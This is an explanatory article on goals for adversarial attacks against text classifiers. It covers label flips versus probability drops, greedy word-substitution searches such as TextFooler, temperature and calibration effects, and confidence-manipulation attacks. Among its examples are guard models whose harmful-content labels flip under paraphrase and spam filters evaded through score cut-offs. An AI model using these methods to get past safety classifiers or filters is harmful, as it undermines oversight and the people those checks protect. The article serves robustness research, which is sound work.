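# Label flips and probability drops as goals of adversarial attacks on text classifiers

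## What does an attack on a text classifier try to change?

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a deliberate edit to a text that changes the classifier's output but not what the text means to a human reader. Text classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, news items into topics, and e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. Researchers attack them to measure how much a model's decisions depend on wording that should make no difference, and to collect difficult examples for training a more robust model. In most published attacks, an edit succeeds only if it changes the classifier's label. Some attacks stop once the probability the classifier assigns to the original label has fallen far enough, in the hope of needing fewer edits.

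### From text to label

A classifier computes a raw number for each class, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Papers usually call these probabilities scores, or confidence scores. The class with the largest probability becomes the label, so very different probabilities can produce the same label. For example, a sentiment model with two classes outputs "positive" whether the probability of that class is 0.51 or 0.99.

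*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a classifier with four news topics. The classifier assigned a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto to the topic World with a probability of 57%. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made it assign the sentence to Sci/Tech with 95%. The original sentence was already close to the line between two labels. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a much higher starting probability. A sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99%, but when "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", it rated the sentence negative with 100%, after rounding. Authors choose such examples for effect, but the second one shows that a high probability on the original text doesn't guarantee that changing the label will take many edits.

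Probabilities are an awkward measure of how far an edit has moved a model's output, because they bunch up near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), spread those regions out. They are 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.20 at 0.90 and about 4.60 at 0.99. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 therefore lowers the log-odds by about 2.40, while a fall from 0.59 to 0.50 lowers them by only about 0.36, although both are nine percentage points. In a two-class model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two raw scores that go into the softmax.

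An edited text that does its job is an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as a modified test input that resembles the original but alters the model's predictions to the attacker's choices. Elsewhere in the same document NIST counts both labels and model confidences as predictions, so the definition leaves room for an attack that moves only a probability. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, are stricter. For a classifier F and a text X, they require

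F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where F returns the label, Sim is a measure of similarity between two texts and ε is the least similarity they accept. The inequality on the left is a demand on the model. The one on the right stands in for the human reader, with a number in place of a judgement.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a Python library described by Morris and colleagues, builds every attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded. A constraint is a test that an edited text must pass to count as valid. The transformation produces candidate edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or misspelling it, and the search method selects which candidates to try on the model and which to keep.

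Without constraints the task would be trivial. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment of the sentence, and that a classifier ought to give a different label afterwards. When they adapted their method from characters to whole words they therefore allowed a swap only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and left function words such as "the" alone. Under those rules they could produce only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. (They call each swap of a character or word a "flip", which has nothing to do with a flip of the label.)

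A common constraint, and an even more common statistic, is the perturbation rate, the share of a text's words that the attacker changed. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, write it for a text of L words as

Pert(X, X′) = (1/L) · Σ 1(wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′),

that is, the number of positions at which the old and the new word differ, divided by the length. The swap of "Perfect" for "Spotless" changes one word in five, a rate of 20%. In a review of 200 words the same swap would give 0.5%, which makes rates hard to compare between short and long texts.

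A researcher can replace one of an attack's four parts and keep the other three. Morris and colleagues, for example, take the search method, transformation and constraints of TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, and apply them to a translation system with the new goal of changing every word of the translation. They also sort sixteen published attacks by their components. Thirteen have a wrong label as the goal, and eight share one search method, the greedy search described below.

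According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the goal function sets both the condition for success and the score that the search tries to raise. In the code for ordinary attacks on classifiers, that score is one minus the probability of the correct class. By default, the attack succeeds when the correct class no longer has the highest probability. An optional setting instead requires that probability to fall below a fixed ceiling, but leaves the score unchanged. An attack that must change the label therefore also searches by lowering the probability of the correct class, and a greedy search makes the same choices under either test until one of them is met.

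### How the greedy search works

TextFooler is the standard example, and many later attacks follow its outline. It begins by ranking the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn, queries the model with the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct class Y has fallen:

Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ).

If deleting a word changes the label by itself, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, so that such words go to the top of the list. The attacker also removes function words from the list. Variants differ slightly; TextAttack, for instance, can replace the word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it.

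TextFooler then works down the list, starting with the top word. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms, removes those that have the wrong part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar from the original, and queries the model with each of the rest. If any of them change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct class, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

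In an example with invented numbers, a classifier gives the review "a touching and clever film" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Removing "clever" lowers the probability to 0.70, removing "touching" lowers it to 0.81 and removing "film" lowers it to 0.95, so the search starts with "clever". Replacing "clever" with "smart" gives 0.90, and replacing it with "crafty" gives 0.58. Neither substitute changes the label, but the search keeps "crafty" because it lowers the probability more. Replacing "touching" with "affecting" then lowers the probability to 0.44, which changes the label to negative and ends the search with two of the five words changed. The first swap lowers the log-odds of "positive" from 3.18 to 0.32, and the second lowers them to −0.24. An attacker who needed only a 0.3 drop in probability would have stopped after the first swap.

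To test how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, once with the ranking and once with words picked at random, changing the same share of words each time. On sentences from film reviews, the full attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random version reduced it to 68.3%. On news topics, the full attack reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, and the random version reduced it to 80.8%. The probabilities evidently help an attacker a great deal, and the experiment understates how much, since even the random version used them to choose among substitutes. Using the probabilities requires many queries, on average 166 for film-review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words.

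The greedy search settles each swap before it looks at the next word and does not go back. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that this makes such searches miss good combinations of positions. Liang and colleagues object to scoring words one at a time, since a prediction may depend on several words together. Both groups are promoting a replacement and mainly criticize attacks that work without probabilities, but their reasoning also applies to TextFooler. Whatever the attacker's goal, the number of words a greedy search changes is therefore only an upper bound on the number needed.

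### Two meanings of "soft-label" and "hard-label"

Papers use this pair of terms to mean two different things, and readers can't tell from a title which is meant.

"Soft-label" and "hard-label" more commonly describe what the attacker can see. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a setting soft-label if the victim model (the model under attack) returns its confidence scores, and hard-label if it returns only the predicted label. Guo and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) use the terms in the same way. Liu and colleagues treat both settings as black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, but *Confidence Elicitation* calls only the hard-label setting black-box and calls access to probabilities "grey-box".

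*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses "hard-label" and "soft-label" to describe what the attacker must achieve. It studies clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered training texts that still carry their correct labels. For those texts, it relaxes the requirement from "hard-label (label flipping)" to "soft-label (probability deviation)", so the alteration has to shift the classifier's probabilities but need not change the predicted label. The attacker has access to the probabilities in either case.

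An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities has *score access*, and one who can see only the predicted label has *label-only access*. An attack has a *flip goal* if it succeeds only when the predicted label changes. It has a *probability-drop goal* if it succeeds once the probability of a chosen class falls by more than a set amount from its value on the original text. These two distinctions give four combinations of access and goal, three of which have clear examples.

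| | Flip goal | Probability-drop goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Score access** | TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | KALLIMA (Chen and colleagues), with scores from the attackers' own models |
| **Label-only access** | HQA-Attack (Liu and colleagues); LBA (Guo and colleagues); PivotAttack (Liang and colleagues) | Not directly possible: a label alone does not reveal how far a probability has fallen |

The entry for KALLIMA needs a qualification, because the attacker reads probabilities from its own models rather than the victim's. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has part of the training data but doesn't know the architecture of the victim's model or how the victim will train it, so the attacker trains several models of different designs on that data. A model that an attacker trains and queries in place of the victim's is called a surrogate model. Attacks also use surrogates under other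 assumptions. *SEP-Attack* mentions an attack that trains one on scores obtained from the victim, while the attacker in *Q-FAKER* (2025) gets no output from the victim and has a single attempt with each text. A fall of 0.3 in a probability on the surrogate may be larger or smaller on the victim's model.

The same confusion appears in software. TextAttack has a goal function named for hard-label classification, but it uses the same success test as the ordinary goal function and, for a classifier, the same score, which is one minus the probability of the correct class. A user who chose it expecting an attack that needs only labels would get a search that uses probabilities at every step.

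TextFooler can be called a soft-label or a hard-label attack, depending on the definition. It is soft-label as Liu and colleagues use the term, because every query returns probabilities, which the attacker uses to rank words and choose substitutes. Chen and colleagues' definition makes it hard-label, because it succeeds only if the label changes. Guo and colleagues combine score access with a flip goal by describing soft-label attacks as editing a text until the predicted label reverses. If TextFooler tries every word in a two-class text and lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51, it returns no adversarial example, and the text is still counted as correctly classified.

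## How do a label flip and a probability drop differ as goals?

In a two-class model, an edit that lowers the original label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 fails under a flip goal, even though it covers 99% of the distance to a flip in log-odds. Under a probability-drop goal, the same edit succeeds if the required drop is less than 0.48. For a text that starts close to the boundary between two labels, however, a drop goal can require a larger change than a flip goal. A developer can also change which edits meet the drop goal by rescaling the model's probabilities, without changing any predicted labels.

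### Four success tests

As before, F(X) is the label of a text X, and F_Y(X) is the probability of its original class Y. An edited text X′ must satisfy the attack's constraints whatever the goal. The goals differ in what they require of the model:

- flip goal: F(X′) ≠ F(X)
- probability-drop goal: F_Y(X) − F_Y(X′) > λ
- score-threshold goal: F_Y(X′) < τ
- far-boundary goal: F(X′) = Z with Z ≠ F(X), and F_Z(X′) ≥ ε

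Chen and colleagues state both a flip goal and a drop goal and, for either one, look for the smallest edit that meets it on their surrogate models. The drop goal is relative to the original probability, so its end point differs from text to text. With λ = 0.2, a text that starts at 0.99 has to fall below 0.79, and one that starts at 0.75 has to fall below 0.55. A score threshold of 0.7 sets the same end point for both, and a text that starts at 0.65 meets it without any edit.

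Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the far-boundary goal in *ADDMU*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples. They add the minimum ε because ordinary searches stop as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the two most probable classes with similar probabilities. They set ε to 0.9 for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news topics, and to 0.7 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so that the model would be about as confident on edited texts as on natural ones.

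TextAttack has an optional argument, target_max_score, that sets a ceiling on the probability of the correct class. Setting it replaces the comparison of labels with a score threshold. In a two-class model, a ceiling of 0.5 therefore reproduces the flip goal, 0.7 lets the attack stop while the label is still correct, and 0.3 makes the attack continue after the label flips.

One of TextAttack's ready-made attacks shows that the same threshold can set a different goal depending on which class it applies to. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), a conference submission by Kuleshov and colleagues, describes a greedy search that replaces words until an objective reaches τ = 0.7 or half of the words have changed. Its example of an objective is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker is aiming for. If that is the objective, the search succeeds when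 the wrong class has a probability of 0.7 or more, which is a far-boundary goal. TextAttack's version sets `target_max_score` to 0.7 and stops once the probability of the correct class falls below 0.7.

All three tasks in the submission (spam, Yelp reviews and fake news) have two classes, so the library's version can stop when the correct class still has a probability of 69%, while under the other reading that probability must fall to 30% or less. The submission's examples fit the stricter reading, because the classifiers gave the wrong label a probability of 89% for an edited spam message and 100% for an edited review and an edited news story. The library's version can count a text as a success while the classifier still labels it correctly, so success rates from the two versions aren't comparable.

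### Distances in a two-class model

With two classes the probabilities add up to one, so each goal amounts to a ceiling on the probability of the original class. The ceiling is 0.5 for a flip, F_Y(X) − λ for a drop, τ for a score threshold and 1 − ε for a far-boundary goal. If p is the starting probability and logit(p) its log-odds, a drop of λ covers the following share of the log-odds distance to a flip:

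(logit(p) − logit(p − λ)) / logit(p).

For a text that starts at a probability of 0.99, the whole distance is ln 99, or about 4.60. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not measured in an experiment.

| Goal, starting from 0.99 | Ceiling on the original class | Log-odds at the ceiling | Share of the distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of more than 0.05 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 40% |
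| Drop of more than 0.1 | 0.89 | 2.09 | 55% |
| Drop of more than 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 71% |
| Score below 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Drop of more than 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 83% |
| Flip | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Flip with at least 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 118% |
| Flip with at least 0.9 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 148% |

A drop of 0.2 is a stricter goal than it looks, because probabilities bunch up near 1. A drop from 0.99 to 0.79 covers about two fifths of the distance to 0.50 in probability, but nearly three quarters in log-odds.

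The share of the log-odds distance to a flip that a drop covers also depends on the text's starting probability. A drop of 0.2 covers 80% of the distance from 0.999, 71% from 0.99 and 61% from 0.90. Below 0.90 the share rises again, to 71% from 0.80 and 100% from 0.70, because the drop ends closer to 0.5. The share never falls much below 61%, so an attacker who picks λ = 0.2 always has to cover most of the distance to a flip.

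The share of the log-odds distance that a drop goal covers can differ from the share of the edits it takes, because each swap changes the output in a jump that can overshoot the goal by a wide margin. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the last swap lowers the probability from 0.9117 to 0.6966, although anything below 0.7946 would have met the goal.

Attacks that aim to flip the label also overshoot. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, report that a film-review classifier's average confidence in its predicted label was 97.1% on the original sentences and 86.0% on adversarial examples. Confidence was lower on the adversarial examples, in line with what Yin and colleagues observe, but far above the 50% at which the label changes. An attack that must flip the label and one that needs only a drop of 0.3 will sometimes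 stop at the same swap.

The starting probability is also an unreliable guide to how easily rewording will flip a label. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's replies for harmful content. They had a language model paraphrase each reply, without searching for wordings that would fool the classifier, and counted the replies whose label changed in at least one paraphrase. With the larger of two versions of Llama Guard, the label changed for 0.25% of replies with a starting safety score of at least 0.75, and for 83% of those with a starting score between 0.25 and 0.75.

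We would expect that pattern from the distances, but the same thing happened to 50% of the replies that had started at 0.25 or below, which are just as far from the boundary on the other side. The percentages in that last band are rough, because it probably held few replies: three of the six models have round figures there (50%, 60% and 75%). Even so, the log-odds describe only the model's output, and experiments are needed to find how many edits a given movement takes.

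### When the drop goal is the harder one

Suppose a two-class model gives a text's original class a probability of 0.6, and the attacker has set λ = 0.2. A flip requires the probability to fall below 0.5, but the drop goal requires it to fall below 0.4. In log-odds, the drop goal is exactly twice as far away as the flip (0.81 versus 0.41, rounded). An edit that lowers the probability to 0.45 makes the classifier wrong but does not meet the drop goal.

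The ceiling for the drop goal is p − λ and the ceiling for a flip is 0.5, so with two classes the drop goal is a relaxation only when

p > 0.5 + λ.

The two goals coincide when a text's starting probability p is 0.5 + λ, and the drop goal is stricter when p is lower. The drop goal is easier only for texts that start above 0.6 when λ = 0.1, or above 0.8 when λ = 0.3. When λ = 0.5, the highest value Chen and colleagues allow, it is not easier for any text.

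How often a drop of 0.2 is a stricter goal than a flip depends on the model. The film-review classifier of Raina and colleagues had an average confidence of 97%, so the drop is probably the less strict goal for most of its texts. But the average doesn't describe the borderline texts, which are usually the easiest to flip. An attacker who wants a goal that is never stricter than a flip can accept either a flip or the drop, whichever comes first.

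### More than two classes

With two classes, a drop of more than 0.5 in the original class's probability always flips the label. That probability starts at 1 or less, so it must end below 0.5, which puts the other class above 0.5.

With four classes, the lost probability can spread over three other classes. A news item might start at 0.97 for World and end at 0.40, with Sports, Business and Sci/Tech at 0.20 each. The probability has dropped by 0.57, but the label is still World. A flip is guaranteed only when the original class falls below 0.25, so a drop of more than 0.75 guarantees a flip from any starting probability. For C classes, that figure is 1 − 1/C.

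The label can also flip after a small drop, as when World falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and Business rises to 0.50. In a four-class model, the flip can happen when the original class's probability is anywhere from just under 0.50 down to 0.25, depending on where the lost probability goes.

This splits the starting probabilities into three ranges. Above 0.5 + λ, every flip also satisfies the drop goal, so the drop goal is milder, as with two classes. Below 1/C + λ, every sufficient drop is also a flip, so the drop goal is stricter. Between those limits, neither goal implies the other. With four classes and λ = 0.2, this middle range runs from 0.45 to 0.70. Ebrahimi and colleagues' example sentence about Soweto, which started at 57% for World, falls inside it. A drop goal of 0.2 would require the World probability to fall below 37%, and the label might change before or after that point.

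With more than two classes, negative log-odds for the original class don't always mean that the label has flipped. If World has a probability of 0.40 and its rivals have 0.20 each, its log-odds are −0.41, which would mean a flip in a two-class model. But World is still the predicted label, because its raw score is higher than each rival's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The distance to a flip is the original class's lead in raw score over its strongest rival, which can't be determined from the original class's probability alone.

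### Calibration and temperature

All of this treats the model's probabilities as fixed, but developers often adjust them after training. The usual reason is calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the predictions that it makes with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. *On* *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026)'s account, the most widely deployed way to bring a trained neural network closer to this is temperature scaling. The developer divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

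probability of class c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the raw score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set of texts most probable. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, T. This leaves their order unchanged, so the label stays the same at every temperature. In a two-class model, the log-odds become logit(p) / T, which has the same sign as logit(p). Pinneri and Louizos prove this for the usual cut-off of 0.5. In their results for the larger Llama Guard, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.256 to 0.174, while accuracy stayed at 72.45%.

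*PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes the same effect in detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model will read). A temperature of about 2 roughly halved the calibration error, but one detector's false alarm rate on a set of difficult harmless texts stayed at 38.25%.

Changing the temperature T therefore doesn't change which edited texts meet the flip goal, but it can change which ones meet the drop goal. The next table shows what a drop of 0.2 requires for the text that starts at 0.99 after the model is rescaled. The last column converts the probability after the drop back to the one the unscaled model would give. These figures again come from arithmetic.

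| Temperature | Probability at the start | Ceiling after a drop of 0.2 | Share of the distance to a flip | Same point on the unscaled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.7999 | 85% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 71% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.709 | 61% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.515 | 94% | 0.57 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the probability-drop goal easier, because the text no longer starts on the flat part of the curve near probability 1, where a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability. At a temperature of 5 the goal is much harder, because the text starts only 0.215 above the probability at which the label flips, and a drop of 0.2 covers nearly all of that distance. A drop of 0.3 would take the original class past the flip, to a probability of 0.15 on the unscaled model.

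A temperature of 5 is high but plausible. Pinneri and Louizos found that 5, the highest value their procedure allowed, was the best temperature for both sizes of Llama Guard and both sizes of ShieldGemma, another family of guard models. For the two Granite Guardian models, the best temperature was close to 1.

Temperature affects the score-threshold goal differently. At a temperature of 5, the text starts at 0.715, so reaching a threshold of 0.7 takes only a small drop, equivalent to a fall from 0.99 to 0.986 on the unscaled model. A far-boundary goal with ε = 0.9 becomes extremely hard to meet, since the unscaled model would have to give the wrong label a probability of about 0.99998. A value of λ, τ or ε therefore means little unless we know how confident the model is, and attackers in two papers that both use λ = 0.2 may face quite different tasks.

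### Extreme confidence and score-guided searches

Changing a classifier's temperature can affect which edits a search finds, but not which edits flip a label. Raina and colleagues trained a classifier built on DeBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, on film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. They made one copy extremely overconfident with a very low temperature and another extremely underconfident with a very high one. Any given text gets the same label from all three versions, so an adversarial example for one is an adversarial example for the others.

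The results of four standard attacks from TextAttack, run with their default settings, nevertheless varied widely. TextFooler reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 89.0% to 17.8%, but the overconfident copy's only to 54.4%. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, reduced the original to 20.1% and the overconfident copy to 65.6%. Overconfidence made much less difference against BAE, which uses a language model to generate substitutes: accuracy was 31.4% for the original and 37.7% for the copy. The underconfident copy was only slightly more accurate than the original under TextFooler (21.0%), but the difference was larger under DeepWordBug (32.2%).

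Raina and colleagues' explanation is that a score-guided search relies on changes in probability, which are tiny when a model's probabilities are extreme. If the probability of the correct class stays close to 1 whichever word the attacker deletes, the resulting ranking of the words is mostly noise. They compared the rankings from the original classifier and the overconfident copy on the same sentences. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, another word-substitution attack.

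This account is incomplete for TextFooler on a two-class model, because dividing the log-odds by a constant preserves their order. In exact arithmetic, the words would keep the same ranking at any temperature. Rounding is the likely cause. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and anything closer to 1 than that becomes exactly 1, so many words tie in the ranking. The underconfident copy had an average confidence of 50.00007%, and there are only about a dozen distinguishable values between one half and that average.

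With more than two classes, rescaling can also change the actual ranking of the words, because it changes how much the lower-scoring classes affect the probabilities. On a news dataset with four topics, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 31.6% for the original classifier, 59.2% for the underconfident copy and 84.8% for the overconfident copy.

This overconfidence can arise without anyone choosing a temperature. Raina and colleagues first noticed it with DDi-AT, a method of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to mislead it. They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalization, a step that rescales each training update to a fixed length. Adding that step to ordinary training, or to PGD, an established form of adversarial training, had the same effect.

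In their simplest remedy, the attacker first calibrates the model by fitting a temperature on ordinary labelled texts. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the rescaled model and tries them on the original one. The table gives the model's accuracy on the film reviews after the attack, with and without this calibration.

| Model | Average confidence | TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration | PWWS | PWWS after calibration |
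|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Underconfident copy | 50.00007% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 27.6% |
| Overconfident copy | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

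Calibration removes almost all of the overconfident models' advantage. It doesn't reduce the underconfident copy's advantage, because the fitting procedure failed to find a suitable temperature. Raina and colleagues therefore had the attacker search directly for the temperature at which a trial attack does the most damage. This lowered the copy's accuracy under PWWS to 20.9%, close to the original classifier's 20.4%. The search is slower than calibration, which needs only predictions on unedited texts, and it sends the model many similar queries, which the operator of a service might notice.

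An attacker could instead reuse adversarial examples found on the original classifier, but this was less effective against the DDi-AT model. With TextFooler, the reused examples left the model with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% when it was attacked after calibration.

Both remedies require the attacker to see either the raw scores or unrounded probabilities, whose logarithms give back the differences between the scores. If a service returns a probability already rounded to 1, changing the temperature cannot recover those differences. The results expose a flaw in how researchers measure robustness, but they are less informative about an attacker who receives only a few decimals.

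Raina and colleagues also tested whether temperature could make a model truly harder to fool. They trained classifiers at a temperature of 200, which forces the model to push its raw scores further apart to fit the training labels. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unedited texts fell by about one percentage point. They measured these gains after calibration, so disruption of the attack's search doesn't explain them. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports a similar benefit against gradient-based attacks for image classifiers trained at high temperatures.

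All these attacks aimed to flip the label. If the goal were a probability drop, extreme confidence would affect which attacks count as successful, as well as the search. In a two-class model, a drop of 0.2 covers 65% of the log-odds distance to a flip for a text at 0.971, the original classifier's average confidence, and 84% for a text at 0.9998, the overconfident copy's average. On the underconfident copy, a drop of 0.2 is practically impossible to reach. PWWS flipped the label of about 72% of the texts that this copy had classified correctly, but the probabilities moved by only about a millionth, and the copy's average confidence on the adversarial examples was 50.00004%.

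## Why would an attacker settle for less than a misclassification?

A lower probability is useful to an attacker when something other than the label depends on it. Many systems act on a score cut-off, so an edit that moves the score past the cut-off changes the outcome even if the label stays the same. Some attackers want the confidence itself to be wrong, because people and programs use it to decide which predictions to check. Others want to waste computation, since some language models do more work on a text when their early predictions are unsure. (Poisoning training data is a fourth use.)

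### Systems that act on a score

Suppose a mail service deletes a message only if its classifier gives "spam" a probability of at least 0.9. A message that starts at 0.97 gets through once an edit lowers it to 0.89, although spam is still by far the more probable class. In log-odds, the distance from 0.97 to the cut-off is 37% of the distance to a flip. The sender has a score-threshold goal with τ = 0.9 and fully achieves it without a misclassification.

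A cut-off can also make the sender's task harder than flipping the label. If the service deleted everything that scored 0.2 or more, the sender would have to cover 140% of the distance to a flip. A drop also doesn't help the sender unless it takes the score below the cut-off. Lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.92 meets a drop goal with λ = 0.04, but the first service still deletes the message.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, collect examples of systems that use confidence in this way. Chest X-ray software marks the images it classifies as normal with high confidence. Security software sends alerts about probable malicious activity, and LegalLens, which looks for legal violations in text, passes its high-confidence findings to further models. Call workers at child-welfare hotlines weigh a risk score against other information, so a changed score could affect a decision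 even without a fixed cut-off. Obadinma and colleagues took these examples from others' publications and did not attack any of the systems.

In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that sorts tweets by sentiment into positive, neutral and negative. They attacked only tweets that it had classed as negative with a confidence of at least 0.5. An attack succeeded if the edited tweet got a different label or if the confidence in "negative" fell below 0.5, the level below which they consider the sentiment ambiguous.

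With three classes, a tweet's "negative" score can fall below the 0.5 cut-off while the tweet keeps its label, for example at 0.45 negative, 0.35 neutral and 0.20 positive. Any label change also means that the "negative" score is 0.5 or lower, so apart from exact ties, the two-part condition is the same as a score-threshold goal with τ = 0.5.

The attack follows TextFooler's outline but requires full access to the model. It ranks words by how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in their vectors, which takes one forward and one backward pass per tweet instead of a query for every word. In one example, the attack changed "i'm trying to find the driver" to "i'm hoping to find the driver".

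The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86% of those classed as negative, replacing two words on average. Subedi and colleagues don't report how many of these tweets changed label and how many only had their probability fall below 0.5. The classifier's accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. If both figures cover all 27,481 tweets in the dataset, at least 2,759 successes would have turned a correct label into a wrong one. The rest, at most 2,287, either kept their label or had a wrong one to begin with.

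They attribute the modest fall in accuracy to their emphasis on stealth. A simpler reason is that the attack doesn't alter tweets classed as positive or neutral, which make up about 72% of the total on the same assumption about the dataset.

The average of two replaced words doesn't show that the milder goal saves edits. In the published pseudocode, the search checks the label after every substitution but compares the confidence with 0.5 only after trying all the important words. If a tweet's confidence falls to 0.45 after the first swap, the search keeps editing it until the label changes or the words run out. The cut-off lets some searches count as successes even though the label never changed, but it doesn't make any search shorter.

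The pseudocode also weakens the constraint on meaning. Subedi and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.9, which their formal definition measures between the original and final tweets. The pseudocode instead compares each new version with the current text, which already contains the earlier swaps, so small changes can add up. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors, two swaps that each score 0.9 could reduce the final tweet's similarity to the original to as low as 0.62.

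### Confidence as the target

In a calibration attack, the attacker changes a model's confidence while keeping its predicted label fixed. Operators often send uncertain cases to an expert and let confident ones through. Lowering the confidence of correct predictions would overload the experts with unnecessary work, and raising the confidence of wrong ones would let errors through unchecked. The attacker avoids flipping labels because the model has to look as accurate as before.

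Obadinma and colleagues define four types:

- An underconfidence attack reduces the predicted class's lead in probability over its strongest rival.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack picks a target at random for each input and moves the confidence towards it, up or down.

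In all four types, the search rejects any change that alters the label. The third type also requires the attacker to know the correct answers, because it treats right and wrong predictions differently.

The maximum miscalibration attack has a theoretical limit. With K classes, the confidence in a predicted label can't fall below 1/K, so a correct prediction can be underconfident by at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong prediction can be overconfident by 1. If the model's accuracy is q, the largest possible calibration error is

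q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K.

For a model with 88.1% accuracy, the value is 0.99 with 100 classes but 0.56 with two, so a two-class sentiment model leaves much less room for this attack.

All the experiments in *Calibration Attacks* are on images. The table shows results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 500 test images from each of two datasets. The attacker could see the probabilities but not the model's internals, and had up to 1,000 attempts per image. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% on everyday objects and 97.2% on traffic signs throughout.

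| Attack | Average confidence, objects | Calibration error, objects | Average confidence, signs | Calibration error, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 98.0% | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 59.1% | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 99.8% | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 59.7% | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 59.9% | 0.399 |

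Overconfidence did little damage because these models were nearly always right, so high confidence was mostly justified. It also took more queries to produce. For object images that started at about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by ten took 36.5. For those that started at 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8.

Log-odds account for part of this difference. A fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the log-odds by 0.54, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 changes them by 0.81, about one and a half times as much. A probability of exactly 1, the nominal target for images that started at 90%, is infinitely far away in log-odds.

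Keeping the label fixed restricts an attacker even on images, where each pixel can be adjusted slightly. When Obadinma and colleagues used the model's gradients, the most effective changes tended to flip the label. To lower confidence without flipping the label, they got the best results by randomly discarding 95% of the pixel changes at each step, but the average confidence on object images still fell only to 74.7%. Text should be harder, because the smallest possible edit is a whole character or word, and a single swap can move the probability far past the decision boundary.

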